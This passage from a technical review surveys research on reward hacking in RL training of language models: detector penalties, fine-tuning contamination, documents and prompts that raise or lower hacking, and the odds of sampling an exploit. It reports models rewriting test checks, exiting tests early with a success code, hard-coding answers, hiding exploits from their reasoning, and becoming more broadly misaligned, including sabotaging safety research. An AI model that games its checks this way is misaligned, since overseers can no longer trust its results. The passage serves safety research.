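In their follow-up, Wong and colleagues used ten seeds per setting and 400 steps per run. They trained the probe on examples of deception from unrelated tasks, whereas the earlier probe was trained using models that had already hacked similar problems. This is a more realistic test, because a designer may not know the exploit in advance. With a penalty equal to the reward for a correct program, hacking emerged in most runs, whether the detector was the probe or a judge based on Qwen3 235B.

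The threshold suggests that these penalties were too small from the start. The following figures come from held-out responses that the researchers used to test the detectors.

| Detector | Exploits caught | False alarms | Exploit pays if the solve rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 59% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |

The model initially solved about 20% of the training problems, so hacking would have raised its average reward even if neither detector had got worse. A policy can also learn which exploits a detector misses and favour them, which lowers the detection rate further.

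With this probe and a 20% solve rate, the penalty would have to be at least 1.9 times the correctness reward to remove the incentive to use the exploit. Above about 2.1 times, false alarms would make honest work earn less reward than giving up. The follow-up tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the correctness reward. The small penalties did not prevent hacking, and larger ones suppressed it more effectively. But 40% of runs collapsed with the largest penalty when it scaled with the probe's score and so affected most responses. The models in these runs typically escaped the penalty by writing short programs that made no attempt at the problem, such as a function that returned its input unchanged. Both problems appeared where the calculation predicts, though the close agreement is partly luck because the calculation assumes a fixed penalty and a constant solve rate.

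The follow-up also weakens the earlier case for screening with perfect labels. None of the three original runs hacked much, but four of the ten longer runs did. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Correct programs that replaced the tests passed the screen and kept their full reward, so training continued to reinforce test replacement. The simple model does not capture this effect because it treats each behaviour as separate, and under that assumption perfect screening would stop the exploit completely.

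### When the detector misses one kind of exploit

An average detection rate can hide an exploit that the detector never catches. For that exploit d is zero, which is below the threshold (1 − s)/(1 + P) as long as honest attempts sometimes fail. Raising P therefore cannot bring the exploit's expected reward below that of an honest attempt.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied imperfect detection with Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then return its solution and the file used to test that solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by deleting the rule that each number must be used once, or by changing the puzzle. The detector caught every case of test replacement but no cases of the other two exploits. Before reinforcement learning,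 the model cheated in 4.7% of responses, and the detector would have caught a little under half of these.

With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but learned to delete the rule instead, which it did in about 26% of rollouts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A designer who relied on the detector would have seen no hacking.

Screening had the same weakness in six simpler tasks with a much smaller model. Both penalties and screening nearly eliminated the detectable exploits but left high rates of the undetectable ones. In one task, the reward included a bonus for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", and the detector recognised all of them except "indeed". A model trained with a penalty learned to say "indeed" consistently.

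Ward and colleagues propose using the detector to control which parameters each rollout updates. They add two sets of parameters to the network, let flagged rollouts update only one of them, and delete that set after training. Flagged exploits keep their full reward during training, so the policy has less to gain from finding exploits that the detector misses. On the arithmetic puzzles, the final model cheated in 1.6% of rollouts, and its solve rate on a version without loopholes rose from 60% to 79%.

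The result is promising, but Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which penalties fail, so we cannot infer from it how common such failures are. Their method also failed on one variant of a sorting task, where the policy exploited the reward on every prompt during training. Because the policy produced no honest solutions to reinforce, it never learned to solve the task honestly, and deleting the extra parameters could not recover that skill.

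## How likely the exploit is before reinforcement learning starts

The equations so far take the exploit's starting probability, p0, as given. It depends on the network's pretraining text, the example responses used in supervised fine-tuning, and the wording of the prompts. Researchers have varied each of these without changing the flaw in the reward, and the share of responses that exploit it has ranged from almost none to almost all.

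### Exploits among the fine-tuning examples

The clearest evidence concerns SFT. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task based on the game Countdown, in which a player combines numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The model receives and edits two files, one containing the puzzle with a blank for the answer and the other containing the function that checks the answer. It can earn the proxy reward by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the function so that it always passes. A separate check against the original puzzle measures the true reward, which training never uses.

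Eight open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were first trained with GRPO, without any SFT on the task. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

Those six models then went through a common kind of preparation, imitating the responses of a stronger model. The stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, attempted about 16,000 puzzles, and the researchers kept the 15,599 responses that passed the check. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes rewrote the check when it couldn't find a solution, and those responses passed too. They made up about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200.

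After SFT, the models still cheated in almost none of their responses. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to peaks of 80% to 90%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles in a final evaluation. But the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and the rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the cheating examples were responsible by removing them and repeating both stages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout the run, and the true reward levelled off at about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. The examples also seem to have determined which exploit the model used. After SFT on the unfiltered data, the model rewrote the check in virtually all of its hacks, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples,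 changed the target number in every hack.

A further experiment varied the share of cheating examples in a set of 2,000.

| Model | Final cheating rate with 5% cheating examples | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 0.40 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.52 |

Cheating also began latest with the 5% share in all three models. The proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. A 10% share of 2,000 examples is 200 bad ones, nearly the same number as in the original data, yet Llama-3.2-3B ended at about 0.8 with this share and below 0.2 with the original data.

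Oddly, Qwen2.5-3B cheated less when SFT with a few bad examples preceded reinforcement learning than after reinforcement learning alone, when it cheated on about 60% of puzzles. A plausible explanation is that the 1,900 honest examples raised its success rate and made it less likely to change the target, but the experiment did not separate these effects.

The habit carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the researchers used a language model to identify which solutions that passed the visible tests had hard-coded the expected answers. The share rose from 0.03 in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 0.38 after SFT and reinforcement learning on Countdown, and from 0.04 to 0.41 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen3-8B was at 0.03 after SFT and reached 0.17 only after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 0.10 to 0.14. These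 models had learned to rewrite a check but now hard-coded answers, so they did more than copy one trick. However, the HumanEval prompt kept the same two-file format and statement that only passing the test earns a reward, which may have made the transfer easier.

### What the model has read about exploits

A model can become more likely to hack without seeing an example of hacking. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. One set described Claude as prone to hacking, and the other described it as never hacking. The models then received requests they could meet by cutting corners, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone. The largest model's hacking rate was 4.7% before the extra training, 9.1%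 after training on the first set alone, and 3.5% after training on the second alone.

They also measured a more blatant exploit, overwriting the tests in a Python task. After a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only answer format, the model trained on the first set attempted this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model without the documents. If those small rates are accurate, the increase would shorten the wait for the exploit by more than three quarters under the softmax law, but by less than a fifth under the replicator law.

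More realistic post-training brought test overwriting back to about zero, but it may not have erased the documents' influence. In another experiment, models went through SFT, after which they reasoned very little about reward, and then trained in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. The models that had earlier been trained on the documents about a hacking Claude ended up reasoning about reward considerably more often.

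The best-known study of this kind is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They told a pretrained model about three ways to pass Python tests without solving the task, using either synthetic documents or descriptions in the prompt. A program could end the test process early with a success code, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that changes failed tests to passes. They then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack, and afterwards it misbehaved in unrelated situations by pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research.

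In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the design at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 documents describing the exploits. After this training, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with at most 7% before. But on coding problems without hints, they hacked at a rate barely above zero, while the original models never hacked.

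With this knowledge, both Olmo models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, in both random seeds, although the prompts contained no hints. Neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers also had to encourage exploration with larger groups of responses and looser clipping, so knowing about an exploit did not guarantee that a model would discover it during training.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used the same three exploits with four other models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on about 47,000 documents, then gave them ordinary instruction tuning with any text that mentioned the exploits removed. After 500 steps of GRPO on hard programming problems, all four models hacked. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly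 added the configuration file. The researchers also ran reinforcement learning on versions of two of the models that had not been trained on the documents, and those versions rarely passed the tests at all.

The documents in that study consistently described the exploits as misaligned behaviour, but they also explained in detail how the exploits work. A warning that contains instructions can make an exploit possible for a model that would not otherwise have produced it. This result need not conflict with the finding that documents about a well-behaved Claude reduce hacking, because those documents described the model's character.

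### Hints and prohibitions in the prompt

The prompt can change the exploit's probability without any training. Golechha and colleagues found that all four of their models learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits, including the GPT-OSS models that had not learned to hack from documents alone. Detailed descriptions in English worked most reliably for the larger Olmo model. EleutherAI had trouble getting Qwen models to hack at all, and found that the models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

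Telling a model not to use an exploit usually helps somewhat, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. The prompts in Golechha and colleagues' main experiment described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, but it learned to use them anyway. In a comparison of six endings for the prompt, the model learned to hack first when the prompt asked for hacking and last when the prompt told it not to. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tried five wordings, from requesting the exploits to forbidding them, and also found that prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking without preventing it. Under the prohibitions, the models often left the exploit out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate.

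Khalifa and colleagues added prohibitions to the prompts of the Qwen2.5-7B model already trained on o4-mini's examples. Cheating stayed below 20%, but much of the honest work suffered too. The true reward stabilised near 0.4 with a mild prohibition and fell to zero with a strict one.

Prime Intellect reports the opposite effect, in which a prohibition sped up hacking. Its experiments secretly rewarded the word "silver". One prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and another said it could optimise for any scoring patterns. The table shows when the word came to dominate the model's responses.

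| Prompt | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | Step 64 | Step 66 |
| "Do not write about metals or metallic colors" | Step 41 | Step 53 |
| Permission to optimise for scoring patterns | Step 51 | Not within 100 steps |

The company suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely even after "do not", especially in small models. It could easily test this by counting how often each prompt produces "silver" before training, but it does not report those counts. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since the word took 58 steps in another of the company's experiments with what appears to be the same basic setup. The prompt ruled out a topic and did not mention the reward, so the result gives little reason to expect that forbidding an exploit by name will backfire. The coding experiments suggest that it usually doesn't.

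### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately permits the exploit in the training prompts only, though one might expect giving permission to be harmful. A typical version is "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case."

Permitting the exploit in the training prompt makes the exploit more likely, so hacking tends to begin sooner. The aim is to change what the model learns from hacking. If a model hacks despite being told not to, training also reinforces ignoring instructions. When the prompt permits the exploit, hacking is compatible with obeying the user, so there is less reason for it to spread to situations where nobody has given permission. This usual explanation fits some of the evidence better than the rest.

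MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, of the remedies they tried, inoculation prompting most reliably prevented the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, confirmed this independently with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. They measured misalignment with a combined score from automated audits and two staged scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with inoculation scored close to models that had never cheated.

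The UK AI Security Institute's attempt was less successful. The misbehaviour that hacking caused there was inconsistent to begin with, reaching 71% in the scenario about framing a colleague but usually staying far lower in the other tests. Of the six prompt endings, the inoculation prompts produced the most misbehaviour in two of the tests. The experiment used a KL penalty and a smaller model, either of which could have affected the result.

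Results also vary on whether the exploit itself disappears with the prompt. In Countdown-Code, two models cheated on nearly every puzzle when the prompt described the loophole and on almost none once the researchers removed the description. But in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode experiments, hacking persisted in some runs. The two Countdown-Code prompts differ by a detailed description of one particular loophole, which may make it easier for the model to tie the behaviour to the prompt.

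Jose and Stastny also tested whether training on documents before reinforcement learning could replace the inoculation prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged, and then learned to hack faster, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. But it ended up more misaligned than models that had received no inoculation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Telling a model that an exploit is acceptable therefore makes the exploit more likely, whether through a prompt or through documents, but only the prompt limited the resulting misalignment.

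### Does a low starting rate prevent the exploit or delay it?

Prime Intellect measured the delay most directly. It trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. Every run had 100 steps of 128 responses. The last two columns of the table below show what the two waiting-time laws from the three-action model predict when simplified to two actions and scaled to match the result for "forgotten".

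| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the responses contain it | Softmax law, about 1/p0 | Replicator law, about ln(1/p0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 218 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 431 | 29 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still rising. The measured delays fall between the two laws. "Copper" started out 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as long. The logarithmic law fits down to about 1.5%, but below that it predicts delays that are much too short. In Prime Intellect's figures, halving the frequency adds about three steps among the common words and more than 50 steps between "copper" and "Tuesday". This suggests that the relationship steepens below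 1%, although Prime Intellect describes it as flattening there.

The lowest percentages in the table are uncertain. The percentages match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 in 640 responses, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single occurrence. The words also differ in ways other than frequency. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model told and made words such as "iron" and "river" much more common.

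In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) controlled the starting rates of exploits. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by 14 such patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages among the patterns between runs, so each pattern's frequency changed while the judge's tendency to accept it stayed the same.

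They combined the two factors into a pattern's exposure, the number of accepted responses of that kind to expect in one training step:

exposure = responses per step × starting probability × share the judge accepts

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six. A refined score, which multiplies the starting probability by how far the pattern's reward exceeds the average and divides by the standard deviation, was slightly better at separating the patterns that took hold from those that didn't. This score is the softmax rate from the toy model with GRPO's normalisation. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted pattern stood out more from the rest of its group.

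In these runs the delay followed the 1/p0 law closely. The onset step, defined here as the start of a sustained rise of at least five percentage points, was proportional to exposure raised to the power −1.03, where the law predicts −1. Lyu and colleagues explain this by supposing that a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold, so a pattern rewarded half as often takes twice as long. They also predicted the onset in advance for six later runs with only two patterns each. All six onsets fell within the predicted range, though earlier than its centre.

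The fit covers a narrow range because the model almost never had enough exposure to patterns at the 0.3% dose to learn them within the 300 steps. Prime Intellect's results may differ partly because the learning rate in their runs was a hundred times higher. The waiting-time laws assume small updates, and a few large ones can get a rare behaviour past the slow early phase.

Without the added examples, the 14 patterns together appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses, and none of the unseeded runs showed any exploitation. At that rate, exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every one of those responses, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that took hold first. By the 1/p0 law, the exploit would have needed thousands of steps to emerge, so in a 300-step run a low starting rate has much the same effect as prevention, even though the incentive remains.

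Prime Intellect concludes that there is no frequency below which an exploit is safe. Its data support this only for behaviours that the run will sample. At a starting frequency of 0.16%, a run of 12,800 responses would contain about 20 examples of the rewarded word even if training did not make it more common. An exploit that requires several unusual steps may be far rarer, and some runs end without any exploit taking hold.

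The number of steps also depends heavily on the training setup. Wong and colleagues' coding model started with a hacking rate of only 0.09% and was hacking after about 100 steps. Deng and colleagues used the same loophole in most of their runs and found that a policy with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer to reach onset. Their other loophole, which gave full reward to programs that passed only the examples in the prompt, shows one way this can happen. Ordinary buggy programs that happened to pass were fairly common at first, and programs that hard-coded the example answers were much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. A likely reason, as with Zhang's test suites, is that bugs differ from problem to problem, whereas hard-coding works on almost all of them.

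This makes it difficult to rule out an exploit by sampling the policy before training. If a designer examines 1,000 responses and finds no exploit, the exploit's rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a rate of 0.09%, which was enough in Wong and colleagues' runs, 1,000 responses would contain no exploit about 40% of the time.

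## Chance: whether a run samples the exploit early enough

Training can reward an exploit only after the policy has produced it, so when an exploit is rare, luck partly determines when hacking starts. In a real run, a one-in-a-billion response gets no reinforcement until the policy samples it, although the equations for the average update include a small reinforcement of it at every step.

### The odds of sampling an exploit

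If each rollout has a probability p0 of being an exploit, the chance that N rollouts include at least one is

1 − (1 − p0)^N, or about 1 − exp(−N × p0) when p0 is small

The table applies this to a run with 1,000 rollouts per step, assuming that p0 stays the same until the first exploit appears.

| p0 | Chance of an exploit in one step | Chance within 100 steps | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | Nearly 100% | 2 steps |
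| 0.0001 | 10% | 99.995% | 10 steps |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 63% | 100 steps |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 steps |
| 0.00000001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100,000 steps |

A run of 1,000 steps would have only a 1% chance of producing the exploit in the last row. Rates this low can easily arise when an exploit requires several unusual choices in a row. Eight choices with a probability of 10% each have a combined probability of 0.00000001. If a hint in the prompt doubled each of those probabilities, the exploit would become 256 times more likely, and the average wait would fall from 100,000 steps to about 390.

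In a study of early warning signs, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of exploits and sampled about 10,000 solutions from the first checkpoint. Two were exploits, of different types. If those counts reflect the true rates, each type would appear about once every ten steps in a run with 1,000 rollouts per step. Four other types, which were generally more complicated, did not appear until exploits of all types made up about 1% of solutions.

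Many of the early exploits looked accidental. At the third checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". Two checkpoints later, only 32 of 192 did. These models learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that a policy can find an exploit by accident before it reasons about exploiting anything.

EleutherAI notes that if an exploit is rare enough relative to the number of rollouts in a run, the policy is very unlikely to learn it. Developers can rarely rely on this, because a sample of responses is usually too small to measure such low rates. EleutherAI's own method for estimating these rates greatly underestimated them early in training, and the policy may have other exploits that nobody has thought to measure.

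### How many examples it takes

A single rewarded exploit may have little effect. Suppose a group of K rollouts contains one exploit and the rest are failures. The RLOO update raises the exploit's logit by α/K, where α is the learning rate, and leaves the logit for honest work unchanged. In a group of eight, the exploit's probability relative to honest work rises by 1% with a learning rate of 0.08 and by 65% with a learning rate of 4.

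Some sampled exploits have no effect, because an exploit gets zero advantage when every other response in its group also earns 1. In a group of eight where the other seven responses are honest attempts, this happens 21% of the time if honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, and 93% of the time if they succeed 99% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues suggested that an exploit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards. If it needs k rewards and appears at a constant rate, this takes k/(N × p0) steps on average, with a standard deviation of √k/(N × p0), where N is now the number of rollouts per step. With 1,000 rollouts per step and p0 = 0.0001, an exploit that needs one reward takes hold after 10 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. One that needs 100 rewards takes 1,000 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The timing therefore varies most, relative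 to its average, when updates are large enough for an exploit to take hold after a few examples.

### Identical starts, different outcomes

Geodesic simulated this with its three-action policy. In one experiment, two actions shared the highest reward and started out equally likely. The average update would keep them equal, but runs that sampled a limited number of responses ended with very different mixtures of the two. Larger groups and smaller steps reduced this spread and kept runs closer to the path of the average update.

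A small group often contains only one of the two actions. Suppose the policy fails 90% of the time and produces each of the successful actions 5% of the time. In a group of eight, there is a 43% chance that neither appears, a 47% chance that only one does, and a 10% chance that both do. If only one appears, the update makes it more likely to appear in the next group. A group of 1,000 would contain about 50 of each, so the first update would raise the probability of both by about the same amount.

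This effect grows with the ratio of the learning rate α to the group size K. Over a fixed amount of training, measured as learning rate times number of steps, the random variation that builds up in the logits is proportional to √(α/K). Raising the learning rate tenfold and cutting the group size tenfold therefore makes this variation ten times larger, before feedback between sampling and reinforcement amplifies early differences.

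Geodesic then simulated the choice between honest work and the higher-reward exploit again, using small groups and large steps. Some starting policies led to a wide range of outcomes. Others looked safe in the smooth model because honest work still dominated at the end of a run of that length, but some simulated runs from these policies happened to sample the exploit early and learned it.

Geodesic asks whether developers could discard early updates that send a run in a bad direction and sample again. Doing so would require a way to recognise the exploit, so it would miss the same exploits as any other detector.

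### Whether a run can miss the exploit forever

These simulations stopped after a fixed number of steps, so they don't show whether a run that missed the exploit would have found it later. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the answer depends on how strongly the algorithm commits to the actions it happens to sample.

An algorithm's committal rate for an action describes how quickly the combined probability of all other actions shrinks when the policy samples that action at every step. If this probability shrinks in proportion to 1/t^c, where t is the number of steps, the committal rate is c. An algorithm with a rate above 1 for some inferior action has a positive probability of sampling that action forever and never finding the best one.

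An example shows why the threshold is 1. Suppose the other actions start with a combined probability of 1/10. If this falls to 1/11, then 1/12, and so on, the chance that none of them appears in n steps is 9/(n + 9). This chance is 8% after 100 steps and 0.9% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as n grows. If the combined probability instead halves at every step, there is an 81% chance that none of them ever appears.

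The ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. The natural gradient raises an action's logit by at least a fixed amount each time the policy samples it, so repeatedly sampling an action shrinks the other actions' combined probability exponentially, and the policy can settle permanently on any action. In the earlier comparison of waiting times, a rare exploit took over quickly under the natural gradient, but when the algorithm learns from samples, a run can also settle permanently on honest work before it ever samples the exploit.

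Mei and colleagues think this helps explain why practical methods related to the natural gradient, including PPO, give such different results with different random seeds. However, their failure result applies to positive rewards without a baseline. They show that with a baseline between the rewards of the best and second-best actions, the natural gradient always finds the best action, because every sample of a worse action makes that action less likely. Under GRPO and RLOO, a policy stops changing when all its responses earn the same reward, instead of making those responses even more likely, so the failure result does not directly apply.

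*Small steps no more* (2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, proves that the ordinary softmax method eventually reaches the highest-reward action at any constant learning rate, even with noisy rewards, assuming no two actions have the same average reward. In that model, early bad luck can delay the exploit but not prevent it. But the proof covers endless training, and the delay may be far longer than any real run.

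### Models that rarely found the exploits

Training can miss exploits that are available throughout. EleutherAI, for example, tried to produce hacking in Qwen3 8B and 14B and largely failed. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and put a clue to the exploit in every problem description. The simplest exploit required only a particular string in a comment, and a harder one required altering the inputs from which the verifier computed the expected answers.

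In EleutherAI's example run, the gap between the rewards from the vulnerable verifier and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs but passed weak tests.

A low inclination to look for exploits may explain the failure. One unlucky seed cannot, because the failure recurred across many training set-ups, and the models were able to learn to hack when asked. A later fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation. After training on 13 types of exploit, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits on problems with new types when the prompt asked for exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

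Even so, Qwen3-4B learned to hack without prompting in the LeetCode experiments, where a single loophole worked on every problem. With 26 types of exploit, examples of each are much rarer. If a step's 1,000 rollouts were divided equally among the types, each would get about 38. An exploit with a probability of 0.0001 on its own problems would then appear about once every 260 steps, compared with once every 10 if it worked on every problem.

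### Models that settled on the first reward they found

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes models that found an easy source of reward and then stopped exploring. The models were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained with GRPO using groups of only four episodes. The tasks were text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves one square at a time. The prompt showed the grid and the possible moves but did not state the goal.

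In a boat race, the agent earned reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of all four sizes learned to step back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. The two largest ended with a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In another puzzle, a shortcut crossed a tile that the proxy reward penalised only when a supervisor was present, while the true reward always penalised it. The models learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

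The researchers tried to make the models explore more. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it, and showing the model more of its past moves didn't help. They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more options. A coefficient of 0.01 did not eliminate the exploits, and 0.1 made the models' output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the bonus varies individual tokens, but finding a different route requires following an unusual plan over many moves.

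They attribute the exploits to a failure of exploration, but the rewards may explain them instead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps almost perfectly without training on the task, yet its proxy reward was only 24, compared with 22 for stepping back and forth. A policy that discovered laps would therefore have gained little by switching to them. In the other puzzle, the shortcut earned more than the safe path whenever the supervisor was absent, so more exploration would probably have confirmed the exploit's advantage.

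A third puzzle gives better evidence of premature commitment, because its proxy and true rewards were the same. The agent could earn about 45 by reaching a goal on an island, with a penalty of 1 for each step. Models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and so avoided further penalties. At 14 billion parameters, one of three runs learned to reach the goal and earned close to the maximum, but this success was not consistent across seeds.

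Exploration can therefore make a model more or less safe, depending on which behaviour earns more proxy reward. It would have helped the models on the island find the intended solution, whereas it helped the models in Golechha and colleagues' coding experiments without hints find the exploits.

### What a single run can establish

A single run that hacks shows that training can reach the exploit, but a run that does not hack is much weaker evidence that training can't, because it may have missed the exploit by chance. If none of n runs hack, the true probability that a run hacks could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at the usual 95% confidence level.

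| Runs without hacking | Highest plausible probability of hacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

Golechha and colleagues ran only two seeds of each GPT-OSS model that failed to learn hacking without hints. A model that hacks in half of its runs would show no hacking in two runs a quarter of the time. Comparisons between training methods need even more runs. If all three runs with one method hack and none of three with another do, a split that extreme would occur one time in ten even if both methods were equally likely to produce hacking. In the LeetCode experiments, a screen that looked safe in three runs failed in four of ten longer runs.

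The final checkpoint of a run can also be misleading. Golechha and colleagues saw an Olmo model learn to hack, collapse to almost no reward, and then learn to hack again more robustly. They do not know why. If training had stopped during the collapse, they would have recorded a model that did not hack.

Running more seeds helps little when the exploit is extremely rare. If one run has a 1% chance of sampling it, ten runs together have only about a 10% chance. EleutherAI's results suggest that prompting the model to look for exploits is a faster way to find out whether the reward has a flaw the model can use, but this doesn't measure how often ordinary training would find the flaw.

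Mei and colleagues recommend running a fast-committing algorithm several times and keeping the best run, since each run has some chance of finding the highest-reward action. If the reward is flawed, keeping the best run selects for hacking. If each run has a 30% chance of learning the exploit, and the exploit earns more than any honest policy, the run with the highest proxy reward out of ten will have learned the exploit 97% of the time.

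## How learning the task can also teach the exploit

A network uses the same parameters to produce all its responses, so an update that reinforces a correct answer also changes the probability of the exploit. Whether that probability rises or falls depends on what exploits have in common with correct answers and with failures.

### Correct, exploiting and rejected responses

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the condition under which training shifts accepted responses towards exploits. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier's verdict is the reward. The derivation assumes that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response, and it follows the average update, as the three-action model does.

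Every response then belongs to one of three groups. It is correct, or it is wrong but accepted, or the verifier rejects it. Moya and colleagues count every accepted wrong response as a hack, including a program with an accidental bug. Two numbers describe the policy:

acceptance p = probability of a correct response + probability of an exploit

hacked share q = probability of an exploit / p

The toy policy starts with 9% honest attempts, 1% exploits and 90% outright failures. One honest attempt in five fails, so 7.2% of its responses are correct, 1% are exploits and 91.8% are rejected. The verifier therefore accepts 8.2% of responses, and about 12% of those are exploits. The average reward equals the acceptance rate, regardless of what share of accepted responses are exploits. As Moya and colleagues prove, that share therefore cannot be determined from the verifier's verdicts alone.

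### When the hacked share grows

Each group has a direction in parameter space that makes its responses more likely as a whole. Call these directions C for correct responses, E for exploits and N for rejected responses. The average update is

update = p(1 − p) × [(1 − q)C + qE − N]

It moves the parameters away from the rejected responses and towards the average accepted response, which mixes C and E in proportion to their shares.

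The ratio of exploits to correct responses rises exactly when q rises. An update changes the logarithm of this ratio according to how far it points along E − C, the direction that favours exploits over correct responses. Rewriting the bracket as (C − N) + q(E − C) gives

rate of change of ln(exploits / correct) = p(1 − p) × [(E − C) · (C − N) + q × |E − C|²]

The dot product in the first term is positive when two arrows point roughly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage and the second hack bias. The hacked share grows whenever their sum is positive.

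C, E and N can be pictured as three places on a map. If there were no exploits yet, training would move from N towards C. Leakage describes where E lies relative to that path. If E lies beyond C in the same direction, learning to be correct rather than wrong also favours exploits over correct answers, and leakage is positive. If E lies back on the same side as N, the path leads away from it, and leakage is negative.

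In a coding task, for example, a model might ignore the tests when it writes failed programs, use them as a check when it writes correct ones, and write exploits entirely around them. Learning to pay attention to the tests would then favour exploits most. If instead failed programs and exploits were both short and careless, while correct programs were long and careful, learning the task would make exploits less likely.

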